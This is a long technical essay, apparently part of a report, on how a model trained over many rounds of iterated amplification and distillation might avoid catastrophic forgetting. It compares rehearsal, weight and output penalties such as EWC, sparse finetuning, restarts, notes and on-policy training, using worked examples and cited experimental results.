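In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal for cases where the old examples no longer exist. Before the new training starts, the designer makes up inputs, often at random, and records the network's outputs. The network then trains on these pairs along with the new examples. Preserving its old outputs for the made-up inputs may also preserve its old outputs for real ones, even though the made-up inputs may be meaningless.

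Whether rehearsal keeps understanding depends on the inputs rehearsed. After learning task A, the two-weight model has the weights (0.5, 0.5). If a made-up input is (1, 1), the old model labels it 1, and rehearsing that pair during task B preserves task A. If the input is (0, 1), the old model labels it 0.5. Rehearsing that pair keeps w₂ at 0.5 while task B lowers w₁ to 0, so the output on task A still falls to 0.5.

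Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, met the same problem with pictures. Rehearsing random noise, labelled by the old network, did nothing to reduce forgetting. They therefore trained a second network, the generator, to produce pictures like those from earlier tasks. For each new task, the old generator makes pictures, the old classifier labels them, and both networks train on a mixture of old-style and new pictures. The classifier's loss is

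L = r · (error on new examples) + (1 − r) · (disagreement with the old classifier on generated pictures),

where r sets the importance of the new task. With this method, called generative replay, a network learned a series of tasks with scrambled digits and kept almost its full accuracy on all of them.

Errors can build up, however, because each generator learns partly from the output of the one before. In *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, on five small sets of pictures in turn. With ordinary generative replay, the pictures it generated for earlier sets became steadily smoother and less detailed, though a T-shirt kept its outline. The damage was much smaller when the new model copied the old one's prediction at every step of noise removal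 instead of learning only from the finished pictures.

A language model can generate its own rehearsal examples, so it doesn't need a separate generator. Marek and colleagues protected their small model through four tasks without storing any examples. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate problems like those it had already learned. They also tried this with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model whose original training data are not public. Given only the start-of-text marker, it produced the beginnings of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Marek and colleagues then trained the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalizing changes in its predictions on such texts. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

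Text that a model generates unprompted probably reflects what was common in its training data, so it may leave out a narrow skill from round 3 that H needs only occasionally. In amplification, the designer usually knows what kinds of questions X has trained on, so a program can generate new permutation questions of every kind, but the answers must come from another source.

### How little old data is enough?

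Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much old text must be mixed into fine-tuning to keep a language model from forgetting. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on general web text, then fine-tuned them on one of 12 narrower subjects, with the old text making up 0 to 5 percent of the fine-tuning data. They concluded that 1 percent was enough to prevent forgetting and hardly affected how well the models learned the new subject.

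Their formula for the result gives a more detailed picture:

loss on old text afterwards = loss before + A · Dᵝ / ((1 + B · p) · N)ᵅ + E

Here the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of weights, D the amount of new text and p the share of old text. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each subject. Mixing in old text divides the middle term by (1 + B · p)ᵅ. With their constants, this much of the middle term remains:

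| New subject | 0.1% old text | 1% old text | 5% old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| Scientific papers | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| Court opinions | 83% | 37% | 13% |

One percent therefore removes most of the forgetting, though the amount varies by subject. The last term, E, is about 0.05 for most subjects and does not shrink. That is a small loss for a model fine-tuned once. It would matter a great deal if it recurred in each of 100 rounds, but these experiments had only one round.

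Rehearsal can also help a model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on a small amount of text about a new subject. Mixing in general web text improved the model's predictions on that subject, in the best case by as much as 1.87 times as many new examples would have. Rehearsal helped most when the model had seen little of the subject before. When they fine-tuned models with eight billion weights, rehearsal raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent.

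Kotha and Liang drew new texts from the same broad source instead of repeating ones the model had already read, much as the 2018 amplification experiments kept producing new permutations of the old kinds.

Developers already combine several of these methods. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, on a mixture that included, for rehearsal, some of its original training data and answers that the unmodified model had written.

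### Should an old question keep its old answer?

A designer who rehearses an old question in amplification can take the answer from the store, from the last saved copy of X, or from the current amplified system. The best source depends on whether X has improved or gotten worse since the question first came up.

The invented scores from the permutation problem illustrate this. X scored 96, 98 and 88 percent on the lowest powers after rounds 1, 2 and 3. If errors are again independent, the rehearsed answers for the middle powers would be right this often:

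| Source of the answer | Used in round 3 | Used in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored since round 2 | 92% | 92% |
| Last saved copy of X | 91% | 80% |
| Current amplified system | 96% | 77% |

In round 3, fresh answers are the best choice because X has improved at the lowest powers since the designer stored the old targets. By round 4, after a round without rehearsal, X has lost some of those abilities, and fresh answers are the worst choice.

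Stored answers take almost no effort to use and can't drift. They can preserve an idea from an expert who has since left, but they preserve mistakes just as well. An early amplified answer about a transit system might be shallow, and rehearsing it will keep pulling the model back to that standard, even if later rounds taught it to do better.

Each rehearsal answer from the latest copy of X takes one call to generate. These answers protect X against losses in the coming round but can't restore anything X has already lost, because the copy has lost it too. Losses from one round therefore carry over into the answers used for rehearsal in the next.

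Fresh amplified answers improve as the whole system improves. They take the most work to produce, because H has to work through each question again with several calls to X. They also fail when rehearsal matters most, after X has forgotten something that H needs.

A designer could store the old answers and also answer a sample of the questions again each round. In round 3 of the example, the stored and new answers would disagree on at most 12 percent of questions, and H could settle those by stepping through the permutation. A sudden rise in disagreements would also be a sign that X was losing something. Comparing answers is harder with open questions, where two good answers may have little in common and H may be unable to tell which is better.

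### A student with a series of teachers

X learns from a different teacher in every round, because the amplified system changes whenever X does. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with image classifiers. A student learned from three teachers in turn and lost access to each one when the next arrived. All the teachers could classify one shared set of pictures, and each had also learned a private set. The sets had the same 20 categories but different kinds of things in each, as if one set's flowers were all roses and another's were all tulips.

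The student never saw the private sets. It got 38 percent right on the first teacher's private set when it trained only on the shared pictures, and 77 percent when it also trained on unlabelled pictures from a set that no teacher had trained on. The teacher's uncertain guesses about unfamiliar pictures apparently contained information about what else the teacher had learned. After the student moved on to the second teacher, its score on the first teacher's set fell to 43 percent.

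To reduce this loss, Michel and colleagues saved a copy of the student after each teacher. While the student learned from the next teacher, it also had to match the copy's outputs on the unfamiliar pictures. In a fuller test, these were the accuracies after all three teachers:

| | First teacher's set | Second teacher's set | Third teacher's set | Average, with shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 48.6% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 71.4% |
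| With outputs from the saved copy | 70.7% | 62.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

The saved copy's outputs worked well at preserving what the student had learned from the first teacher, but the student then learned less from the latest teacher. The method also depended on suitable pictures. When the researchers replaced the unfamiliar set with handwritten digits, the average was 57 percent with the saved copy and 60 percent without it, and results varied widely between runs.

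For amplification, this suggests that a designer could preserve some abilities by rehearsing related questions, even without the original ones, but that badly chosen questions would preserve little. In amplification, however, the student's forgetting can also make the next teacher worse, which could not happen here because the teachers were independent of the student.

### Starting again from the base model

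A designer can restart from the base model after each round instead of training one network through all of them. The designer adds the round's new targets to an archive, discards the trained weights, and trains the base model from before round 1 on the whole archive in random order. Training in round 4 then can't damage what X learned in round 3, because X learns the material from both rounds together. X may still lack capacity or learn some of the material badly. The results of earlier rounds survive only in the archive, so the base model has to work out any understanding behind the answers again each time.

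Several methods have restarted in this way. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers and kept the attempts that ended correctly. Each round, they fine-tuned the original model, rather than the previous round's model, on these attempts to avoid overfitting. Avi Singh and colleagues also restarted each round in ReST-EM (2023), and found that this scored about as well as continuing on the trained tasks and better on other tasks. Neither method accumulated an archive. The current model answered the same problems again each round, and a check against known answers filtered out mistakes. Amplification can't use such a check for most questions of interest.

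Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason to restart. They trained a network to classify pictures for 2,500 passes through the data. In one version, all the labels were wrong at first, and the researchers gradually corrected them over the first 1,000 passes. After another 1,500 passes with correct labels, the network was almost as accurate on the training pictures as one that had seen correct labels from the start, but clearly worse on new pictures. Gradually enlarging the dataset during the first 1,000 passes did similar lasting harm.

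Something similar happens to X during amplification, because many of its early targets are wrong. Rehearsing correct examples might not undo the damage, since 1,500 passes over correct labels did not. Igl and colleagues' solution, Iterated Relearning, regularly trains a new network to copy the current one's outputs, then continues with the new network. It improved performance on unfamiliar levels of several games. But the new network learns to copy using only recent data, so it would not inherit an old ability that those data never use. The networks were small and started from random weights, and a pretrained language model may be less sensitive to its early rounds.

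An archive also limits model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of training successive generations of models, either replacing the old data each time or adding new data to it. They found that replacing the data made models progressively worse, while accumulating it kept the error bounded.

They proved this for a simple linear model, and the reason is easy to follow. Suppose that fitting one generation's data adds a random error with variance v. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, the errors add up to n · v after n generations. If all the data stay, the newest data make up 1/n of the total in generation n, so the new error counts for only 1/n and its variance for 1/n². The sum is

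v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64 · v. After 100 generations, replacing gives an error variance of 100 · v and accumulating gives 1.63 · v.

Replacing a network a few times may do little harm on an easy task. Shin and colleagues trained five networks in sequence to recognise digits. Each network after the first was trained from scratch on pictures that the previous one had generated and labelled. Accuracy fell from 98.81 percent in the first network to 98.56 percent in the fifth.

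The proof concerns random errors around a correct starting dataset. If H always makes the same mistake, averaging does not remove it. Unlike the model generations in the proof, amplification can also produce better targets over time, in which case the oldest targets in the archive are the worst. An archive therefore works best if the designer can replace answers that turn out to be wrong while keeping the questions.

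Developers of language models seldom retrain from scratch. Masip and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners typically retrain on all their data when they add something new, but this has become extremely expensive for the largest models. According to Marek and colleagues, developers now commonly fine-tune an existing model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting in such training, but reports that it did not make up for leaving a subject out of the original pretraining. Restarting from the base model would not fix that either, because every restart begins with the same pretrained weights.

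### What would 100 rounds cost?

Suppose that every round produces the same number of new examples and that X trains once on everything accumulated so far. Over 100 rounds it processes

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 = 5,050

rounds' worth of examples, compared with 100 if it trained only on new ones. Restarting from the base model each time costs the same. If the current amplified system also had to answer every old question again, it would produce 4,950 rounds' worth of extra answers.

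Making old examples a fixed share of the training data requires much less training. As Kotha and Liang note, a share ρ requires 1/(1 − ρ) times as many training steps to cover the same new material, so a 10 percent share adds about 11 percent more steps. In round 100, however, that 10 percent has to cover 99 earlier rounds, so each supplies about 0.1 percent of the batch. At that share, most of the middle term in Bethune and colleagues' formula remains for scientific papers and court opinions.

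In the earlier example of loss and relearning, X kept 83 percent of its round 1 knowledge after 100 rounds with rehearsal and 13 percent without. But round 1 makes up a smaller share of the rehearsal as rounds accumulate. If the share of missing knowledge that X regains each round shrinks in proportion (from 10 percent to 5, 3.3 and so on), X keeps only about 18 percent after 100 rounds.

This is probably too pessimistic for rounds that teach related things, since an example from round 40 may also exercise a skill from round 10. Bethune and colleagues' models kept their general knowledge without a share reserved for each web topic. But rounds on unrelated subjects would have to split the same small share. The designer could then test X on every old subject and rehearse most the ones where its scores are falling.

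Occasional restarts are another compromise. If the designer trains on new examples alone in most rounds but restarts on the whole archive every tenth round, the total is 90 + (10 + 20 + … + 100) = 640 rounds' worth of examples. At a loss of 2 percent per round, X would forget at most about 17 percent of a round's material before the next restart. Between restarts, H would be working with the weakened X, so the targets archived in the later rounds of each cycle would contain more mistakes.

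### Notes kept outside the weights

An archive of answers omits how the amplified system reached them. The designer could also save written notes, such as a sentence explaining how to halve an exponent. In a later round, the amplified system could read these notes while answering old questions, and context distillation could train X to answer the questions without them. Even in round 50, the notes could still supply an idea from an expert who had left.

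Researchers have mostly tested notes in a simpler role, as something for an AI agent to consult while its weights stay fixed. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, and the layout changes halfway through. They measured the benefit of experience as

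gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 percent, when it could reread its whole history, and gained 18.2 percent when it kept its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent from the full history and 7.8 percent from notes. Stored memories sometimes misled the agents because they contained hasty generalizations or outdated facts. But Sonnet's notes were the best at carrying knowledge over to changed conditions, which later rounds of amplification would also require.

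Stronger models have appeared since, but *SCLATE* (September 2026) found a similar pattern. Across ten models, adding a separate memory system did not reliably improve on the memory built into the agent's software.

The form of the notes matters too. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation, first 200 of the form "put X in Y" and then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". Some agents stored full records of what they had done, and others stored general advice drawn from such records. Experience with the first kind of task lowered success on the second by 9.5 points for agents with full records, but raised it by 6.5 points for agents with advice. The old records described taking an object and putting it somewhere, and did not include cleaning it first.

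Those two figures exaggerate the difference, because both groups ended up at about the same level, 71 and 72 percent. When the agents practised only the second kind of task, they had succeeded much more often with full records (80.5 percent) than with advice (65.5 percent). Advice had a clearer advantage in another simulated environment, where agents succeeded 55 percent of the time with advice and 46 percent with full records. Learning a second task there lowered success on an earlier one by 4 points with full records but raised it by 3.5 points with advice. Hu and colleagues conclude that old and new memories can interfere even when the weights stay fixed, because they compete for the limited amount of text an agent can read at once.

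In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed some task sequences so that later tasks reused solutions or evidence from earlier ones. In sequences without this guarantee, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. Amplification is closer to the sequences with planned reuse, because its later questions build on earlier ones, so notes should be more useful in amplification than in a random series of jobs.

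None of these benchmarks tested notes as material for rehearsal. Mistakes would be more serious there, because training on answers drawn from a false note could put the mistake into X's weights, and deleting the note would not remove it from them. Using notes well is also partly a learned skill. When the SCLATE researchers trained a model with four billion weights to work with its memory system, it wrote more informative notes, and its accuracy on a separate test rose by up to 11.8 points. That skill is stored in the weights, so X would have to rehearse it too.

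## Would penalties on change keep it, and at what cost to new learning?

Regularization is meant to protect old abilities with fewer old examples than rehearsal needs, or none. It adds a penalty to the loss for changing the weights or outputs that earlier learning depends on.

### Tying weights to their old values

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC makes the weights that mattered most for an old task harder to change. They took the idea from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow larger and stay that way for months, even while the mouse learns other things. When experimenters selectively erased those connections, the mouse forgot the skill.

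The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible setting of the weights, θ, in the light of the data. For task A followed by task B, it becomes

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

Ordinary training on B maximizes only log p(B | θ). The other term, log p(θ | A), is the log of the posterior from task A, the probability of each parameter setting given A's data. This posterior serves as the prior for task B. A learner that had this term exactly could discard A's data without losing any information it needs.

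Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it near θ_A, the weights at the end of training on A. These weights are at a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the loss around them has roughly the shape of a bowl:

loss on A ≈ constant + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ_A,ⱼ), summed over all pairs of weights.

H describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. As Huszár (2017) explains in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, when the model fits A almost perfectly, H is close to the number of examples times a matrix called the Fisher information, F. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on the weights. For a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number for each weight:

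Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)², over questions x from task A and answers y sampled from the model.

The model then trains on B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²,

where λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer where Fᵢ is larger.

In the original experiments, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently in each task. With ordinary training, it forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning new tasks properly. With EWC, it learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting and slightly worse learning of new tasks.

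Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, returning to some games several times. Human-level play on a game counted as 1 point, for a maximum of 10. The network never reached a total of 1 without EWC, but it learned to play several games with EWC. The network with EWC also had other help, including a separate store of recent experience and a few reserved weights for each game.

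*Continual Learning* (2020) reports that EWC failed on a series of robot tasks. With a low penalty weight (λ), the network forgot earlier tasks, and with a high one it learned nothing new. The researchers found no value in between that worked.

### Why the usual approximation fails on two weights

The two-weight model shows how this can happen. After task A, which has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, its weights are (0.5, 0.5). Both inputs are 1, so both weights have a Fisher importance of 1, if we read the output as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1. Training on task B, with the input (1, 0) and the target 0, then minimizes

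½w₁² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²].

Nothing pulls w₂ away from 0.5, and w₁ settles somewhere between its old value and 0, the value that B needs.

| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal, λ = 9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

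With the diagonal penalty, the errors on the two tasks always add up to 0.5. Changing λ only divides that error differently between them.

The full Fisher matrix also has 1s off the diagonal, which turns the penalty into

(λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 1, so w₁ can fall by 0.5 without hurting performance on the task if w₂ rises by 0.5. The diagonal penalty still penalizes both changes, because it leaves out the term for how one offsets the other.

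Some approximations fall between these two extremes. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies networks that generate pictures, uses a matrix that describes a single direction in the space of weights and needs only about as much storage as the diagonal. This matrix would be exact for the two-weight model, where task A has one example, but an old ability of a language model probably depends on many directions.

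Another weakness is that many programs estimate importance from the correct answers in the training data instead of from answers sampled from the model. If the model already gives the correct answer confidently, the slope is almost zero, and the weights that produce it seem unimportant. Liu and Chang (2026) describe this flaw in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent, the importance contains the factor (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. At 99 percent the factor is 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. In the two-weight model, which fits task A perfectly, this estimate gives both weights an importance of zero, so EWC does not protect A at all.

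A distillation round usually ends when X answers most of its training questions confidently, so this version of EWC would give the least protection to what X had learned best. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the network's scores when calculating importance, which makes confident correct answers count heavily. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, instead divides out the size of each example's error signal, which also works for tasks other than classification. This correction raised accuracy on one set of image-classification tasks by 2.00 percentage points over ordinary EWC. The gain is small, so the flaw probably explains only part of EWC's trouble.

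### Penalties on outputs

A designer can also penalize changes in the model's answers and leave the weights free to move. In Learning without Forgetting, a method by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, the designer freezes a copy of the model before the new training begins. The loss is then

L(θ) = (loss on the new targets) + λ · average over x of KL( p_old(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ),

where p_old gives the frozen copy's probabilities and x ranges over the new questions. The method needs no old data.

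As with rehearsal, the choice of questions matters a great deal. In the two-weight model, penalizing changes to the answer for A's input, (1, 1), is the same as using the full Fisher penalty, and it leads to the correct weights, (0, 1). Learning without Forgetting would apply the penalty to B's input, where the frozen copy outputs 0.5, so it would resist the change that B requires. With the penalty and B's loss weighted equally, the weights end up at (0.25, 0.5), the same poor compromise as with diagonal EWC.

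Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by penalizing changes on texts the old model had generated. For context distillation, the designer could include some prompts with the helpful text, so that X also keeps its ability to use such text.

### Letting fewer weights move

Some methods limit which weights can change. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, U and V, so that the layer uses W + UV. If a layer has 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W has 16 million entries. If U is 4,000 by 32 and V is 32 by 4,000, they have only 256,000 entries between them.

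Training fewer weights does not guarantee less forgetting. In the two-weight model, training only w₁ on task B leads to (0, 0.5), the same point that ordinary training reaches. Training only w₂ leaves B unlearned. A restriction helps if it allows the weights to change in the right direction, which here means lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) chose the weights more selectively in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. One layer of their language model looks up a few entries for each token in a table of a million memory slots. Some slots are useful for almost any text, for example because they help with grammar. The researchers therefore updated only slots that the new material used often and ordinary text used rarely. They scored each slot as

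(its share of lookups in the new batch) × log( 1,001 / (1 + number of ordinary batches that used it) ),

based on 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot that every ordinary batch used scores zero, while for a slot that none of them used, the share is multiplied by about 6.9.

The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, and each step updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots in its table. Its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent when all the weights could change. Neither of those methods learned the new facts any better. Updating every slot that the new facts used also caused catastrophic forgetting, so the table alone did not protect the model.

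Lin and colleagues trained their model with the memory table from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were pretrained without them. It also reports little forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. However, the balance between learning and retention depended on the task.

These experiments measured whether new facts damaged what the model had learned in pretraining. To protect earlier rounds of amplification, the designer would have to include questions from those rounds in the "ordinary" batches. Otherwise the slots that hold σ² might look unused, and a later round could overwrite them. A round that builds on σ² may also need to change some of the same slots.

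### What remains after 100 updates?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on 100 sets of questions in turn. They then asked it all the questions again. One series used random codes, another invented facts, and another real facts that the model had not known. These are the average scores over all three:

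| Method | Still correct after 100 sets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of one adapter | 1.2% |
| A new adapter for each set, merged into the weights afterwards | 2.9% |
| EWC | 3.3% |
| Output penalty, with the previous model as reference | 4.2% |
| Rehearsal of texts generated by the previous model | 8.1% |
| Rehearsal and merged adapters | 32.4% |
| Rehearsal, merged adapters, output penalty and weight penalty | 34.9% |

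The weight penalty in the last row is Synaptic Intelligence, a method related to EWC that measures each weight's importance by how much changes to that weight reduced the loss during training.

Neither kind of penalty had much effect alone. Adding both penalties to rehearsal and merged adapters raised the average by 2.5 points, less than the difference between some runs of the same method. The average without the output penalty was even higher, at 37.2 percent, but that version ranked less consistently across the three series.

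Even the full combination only slowed forgetting. Accuracy on a set of questions fell by half after one or two more sets with ordinary training, and after 19 to 32 with the combination. General ability also fell. The original model averaged 69.4 percent on four tests of mathematics and knowledge, but after the 100 sets of invented facts, a version with rehearsal, a weight penalty and merged adapters scored 13.0 percent. Keeping the adapters separate and discouraging overlap between them raised this to 26.8 percent.

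This test was harsh because unrelated facts give a model little to reuse and Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed. Their version of EWC also used the correct answers to estimate importance, so it had the weakness that Liu and Chang describe. Rounds that build on one another might go much better, but these results give no reason to expect penalties alone to preserve X's knowledge for 100 rounds.

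Penalties can also make new learning harder as they accumulate. Suppose that one weight matters equally in every round, and that each round adds a penalty of strength 1 on changing it. In round n, the penalties from earlier rounds limit the weight to moving 1/n of the way to its new best value, which is a tenth of the way in round 10 and a hundredth in round 100. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model with EWC got 89 percent of the invented facts right immediately after learning them, compared with 96 percent for ordinary training.

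Huszár found that keeping a separate penalty for each old task, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did, counts the early tasks more than once. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so penalizing changes from both sets of old weights counts A twice. Huszár proposed a single penalty on changes from the latest weights, with each weight's importance summed over the old tasks.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) made old springs weaken over time in *Progress & Compress*. Their method looks a lot like repeated distillation: a temporary network learns each new task, and a permanent network then learns to imitate it while EWC protects its earlier skills. After each task, the total importance becomes

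F_total = γ · (old F_total) + F_new,

with γ below 1. The next penalty multiplies this total by γ again. If γ is 0.9 in the example above, the weight can always move at least a tenth of the way. But 50 rounds later, the springs from round 1 have only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, of their original strength. Schwarz and colleagues consider such gradual forgetting necessary because a network of fixed size has to make room for new tasks.

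### Protecting answers that need correcting

Amplification is meant to change some of X's answers, and a penalty on change can hinder those changes. Suppose X answers σ⁴(1) with 2, which is wrong, 90 percent of the time, and with 7, which is right, 10 percent of the time. The amplified system answers 7. If the new target and the old model count equally, the loss is lowest when X averages them, giving 7 a probability of 55 percent and 2 a probability of 45 percent. If the old model counts three times as much as the target, X will still give the wrong answer about 68 percent of the time.

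If the reference model stays frozen, the probability of the wrong answer stays at 45 percent however often amplification corrects it. If the designer replaces the reference with the latest X after each round, that probability falls to 22.5 percent and then to about 11. But if the targets became wrong, updating the reference would let the probability of a correct answer fall just as fast. A frozen reference would limit that damage, but it cannot protect anything X learned after the freeze.

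Weight penalties involve the same conflict, but it is harder to see because nobody knows which penalties are holding a mistake in place. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* criticizes EWC and related methods for preventing forgetting without providing a way to discard outdated information.

Output penalties are easier to apply selectively. The designer could limit them to old questions that have no new target in the current round, and leave out any answers that H has found to be wrong. But the method would then be almost the same as rehearsal with answers from the last saved copy of X.

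### When a network stops learning

A network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, even while it remembers its old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88 percent of new pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no middle layers.

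In another experiment, a network started with five kinds of picture and received five more at a time until it had 100, while still training on all the earlier pictures. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the old pictures stayed in the training data; the network had become less able to learn despite full rehearsal.

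The problem can appear even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about the first 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. Many units in the networks had become inactive or nearly identical to others, and the weights in the robot's network had kept growing.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful units with new random ones. It scores each unit by a running average of

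|the unit's output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).

A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it does not change the network's answers. The method then protects it from replacement for a while. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 training steps. This prevented the loss of plasticity in both picture experiments. A simpler penalty that pulls all weights towards zero also worked well on the pairs of pictures, and the networks kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. EWC pulls weights towards their old values instead, so it may not have this benefit.

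It is unclear how much this matters for a large language model. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model still learned an average of 96 to 98 percent of each new set with ordinary training, so 100 updates did not seriously harm its ability to memorize. But learning a new skill may be harder than memorizing short answers, and the researchers also started each set with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

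Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the plasticity study, made a stronger claim in the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they tested whether networks could keep learning, which the paper distinguishes from forgetting.

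Continual backpropagation might cause some forgetting. It measures each unit's usefulness on recent training data, so a unit needed only for questions from round 3 could be rated useless in round 50. Keeping those questions in the training data would reduce this risk.

### Forgetting on purpose

Some forgetting can be useful. In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to 10 percent of a network's training pictures. The network learned all the labels, including the wrong ones. When the researchers disturbed its weights, for example by resetting a random subset, it forgot the wrong labels much more than the right ones. It also forgot difficult pictures more than easy ones.

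They used this to improve learning from small sets of pictures. They repeatedly reset a network's later layers, where they expected it to store more of the difficult cases, and retrained it after each reset. The network then did better on new pictures than one trained for the same total time without resets. The method brought no significant gain on two standard collections with more examples of each kind.

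Distillation can have a similar effect if the student trains only briefly. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents invent a language and each new agent has limited time to imitate the previous one. Regular patterns, such as a fixed symbol for each colour, are easier to learn than arbitrary names, so they are more likely to be passed on.

For X, scattered mistakes in the early targets are like the wrong labels. A partial reset, or a short period of imitation, might remove them while keeping the general rule for combining powers. A mistake that H makes every time would probably survive, because X could learn it as a rule. The same methods might also remove rare but correct answers. Zhou and colleagues could restore the difficult pictures by retraining on the full dataset, but a designer without an archive of earlier rounds could not restore lost answers this way.

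## Does training on the model's own outputs prevent forgetting?

Designers can add rehearsal or penalties to training to protect old abilities. They can also change whose text the model learns from. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it wrote itself, and off-policy when the text comes from another system or from the same model under other conditions.

Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime. The student, working without help, writes "91 is prime, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it." The teacher is the same model given a worked solution, and it writes "No, since 7 times 13 is 91." Off-policy distillation trains the student to produce the teacher's sentence. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own sentence, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next word at each point in that sentence. After "91 is", the teacher gives "not" a higher probability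 than "prime", so the student learns to do the same.

On-policy training should disturb the student less because the student already gives most of its own words a high probability, so only a few predictions need correcting. A teacher's text may differ in tone, layout and length as well as in the answer, and every difference produces an error. By the rule from the two-weight model, larger errors do more damage to other answers. The student's own text also contains its typical mistakes, so the student can learn to recover from them.

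### Many right answers, some closer than others

*RL's Razor* explains more exactly why on-policy training forgets less. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A model with three billion weights could reach the same score on new tasks (mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools) with either method, but it lost much less of its older ability with reinforcement learning.

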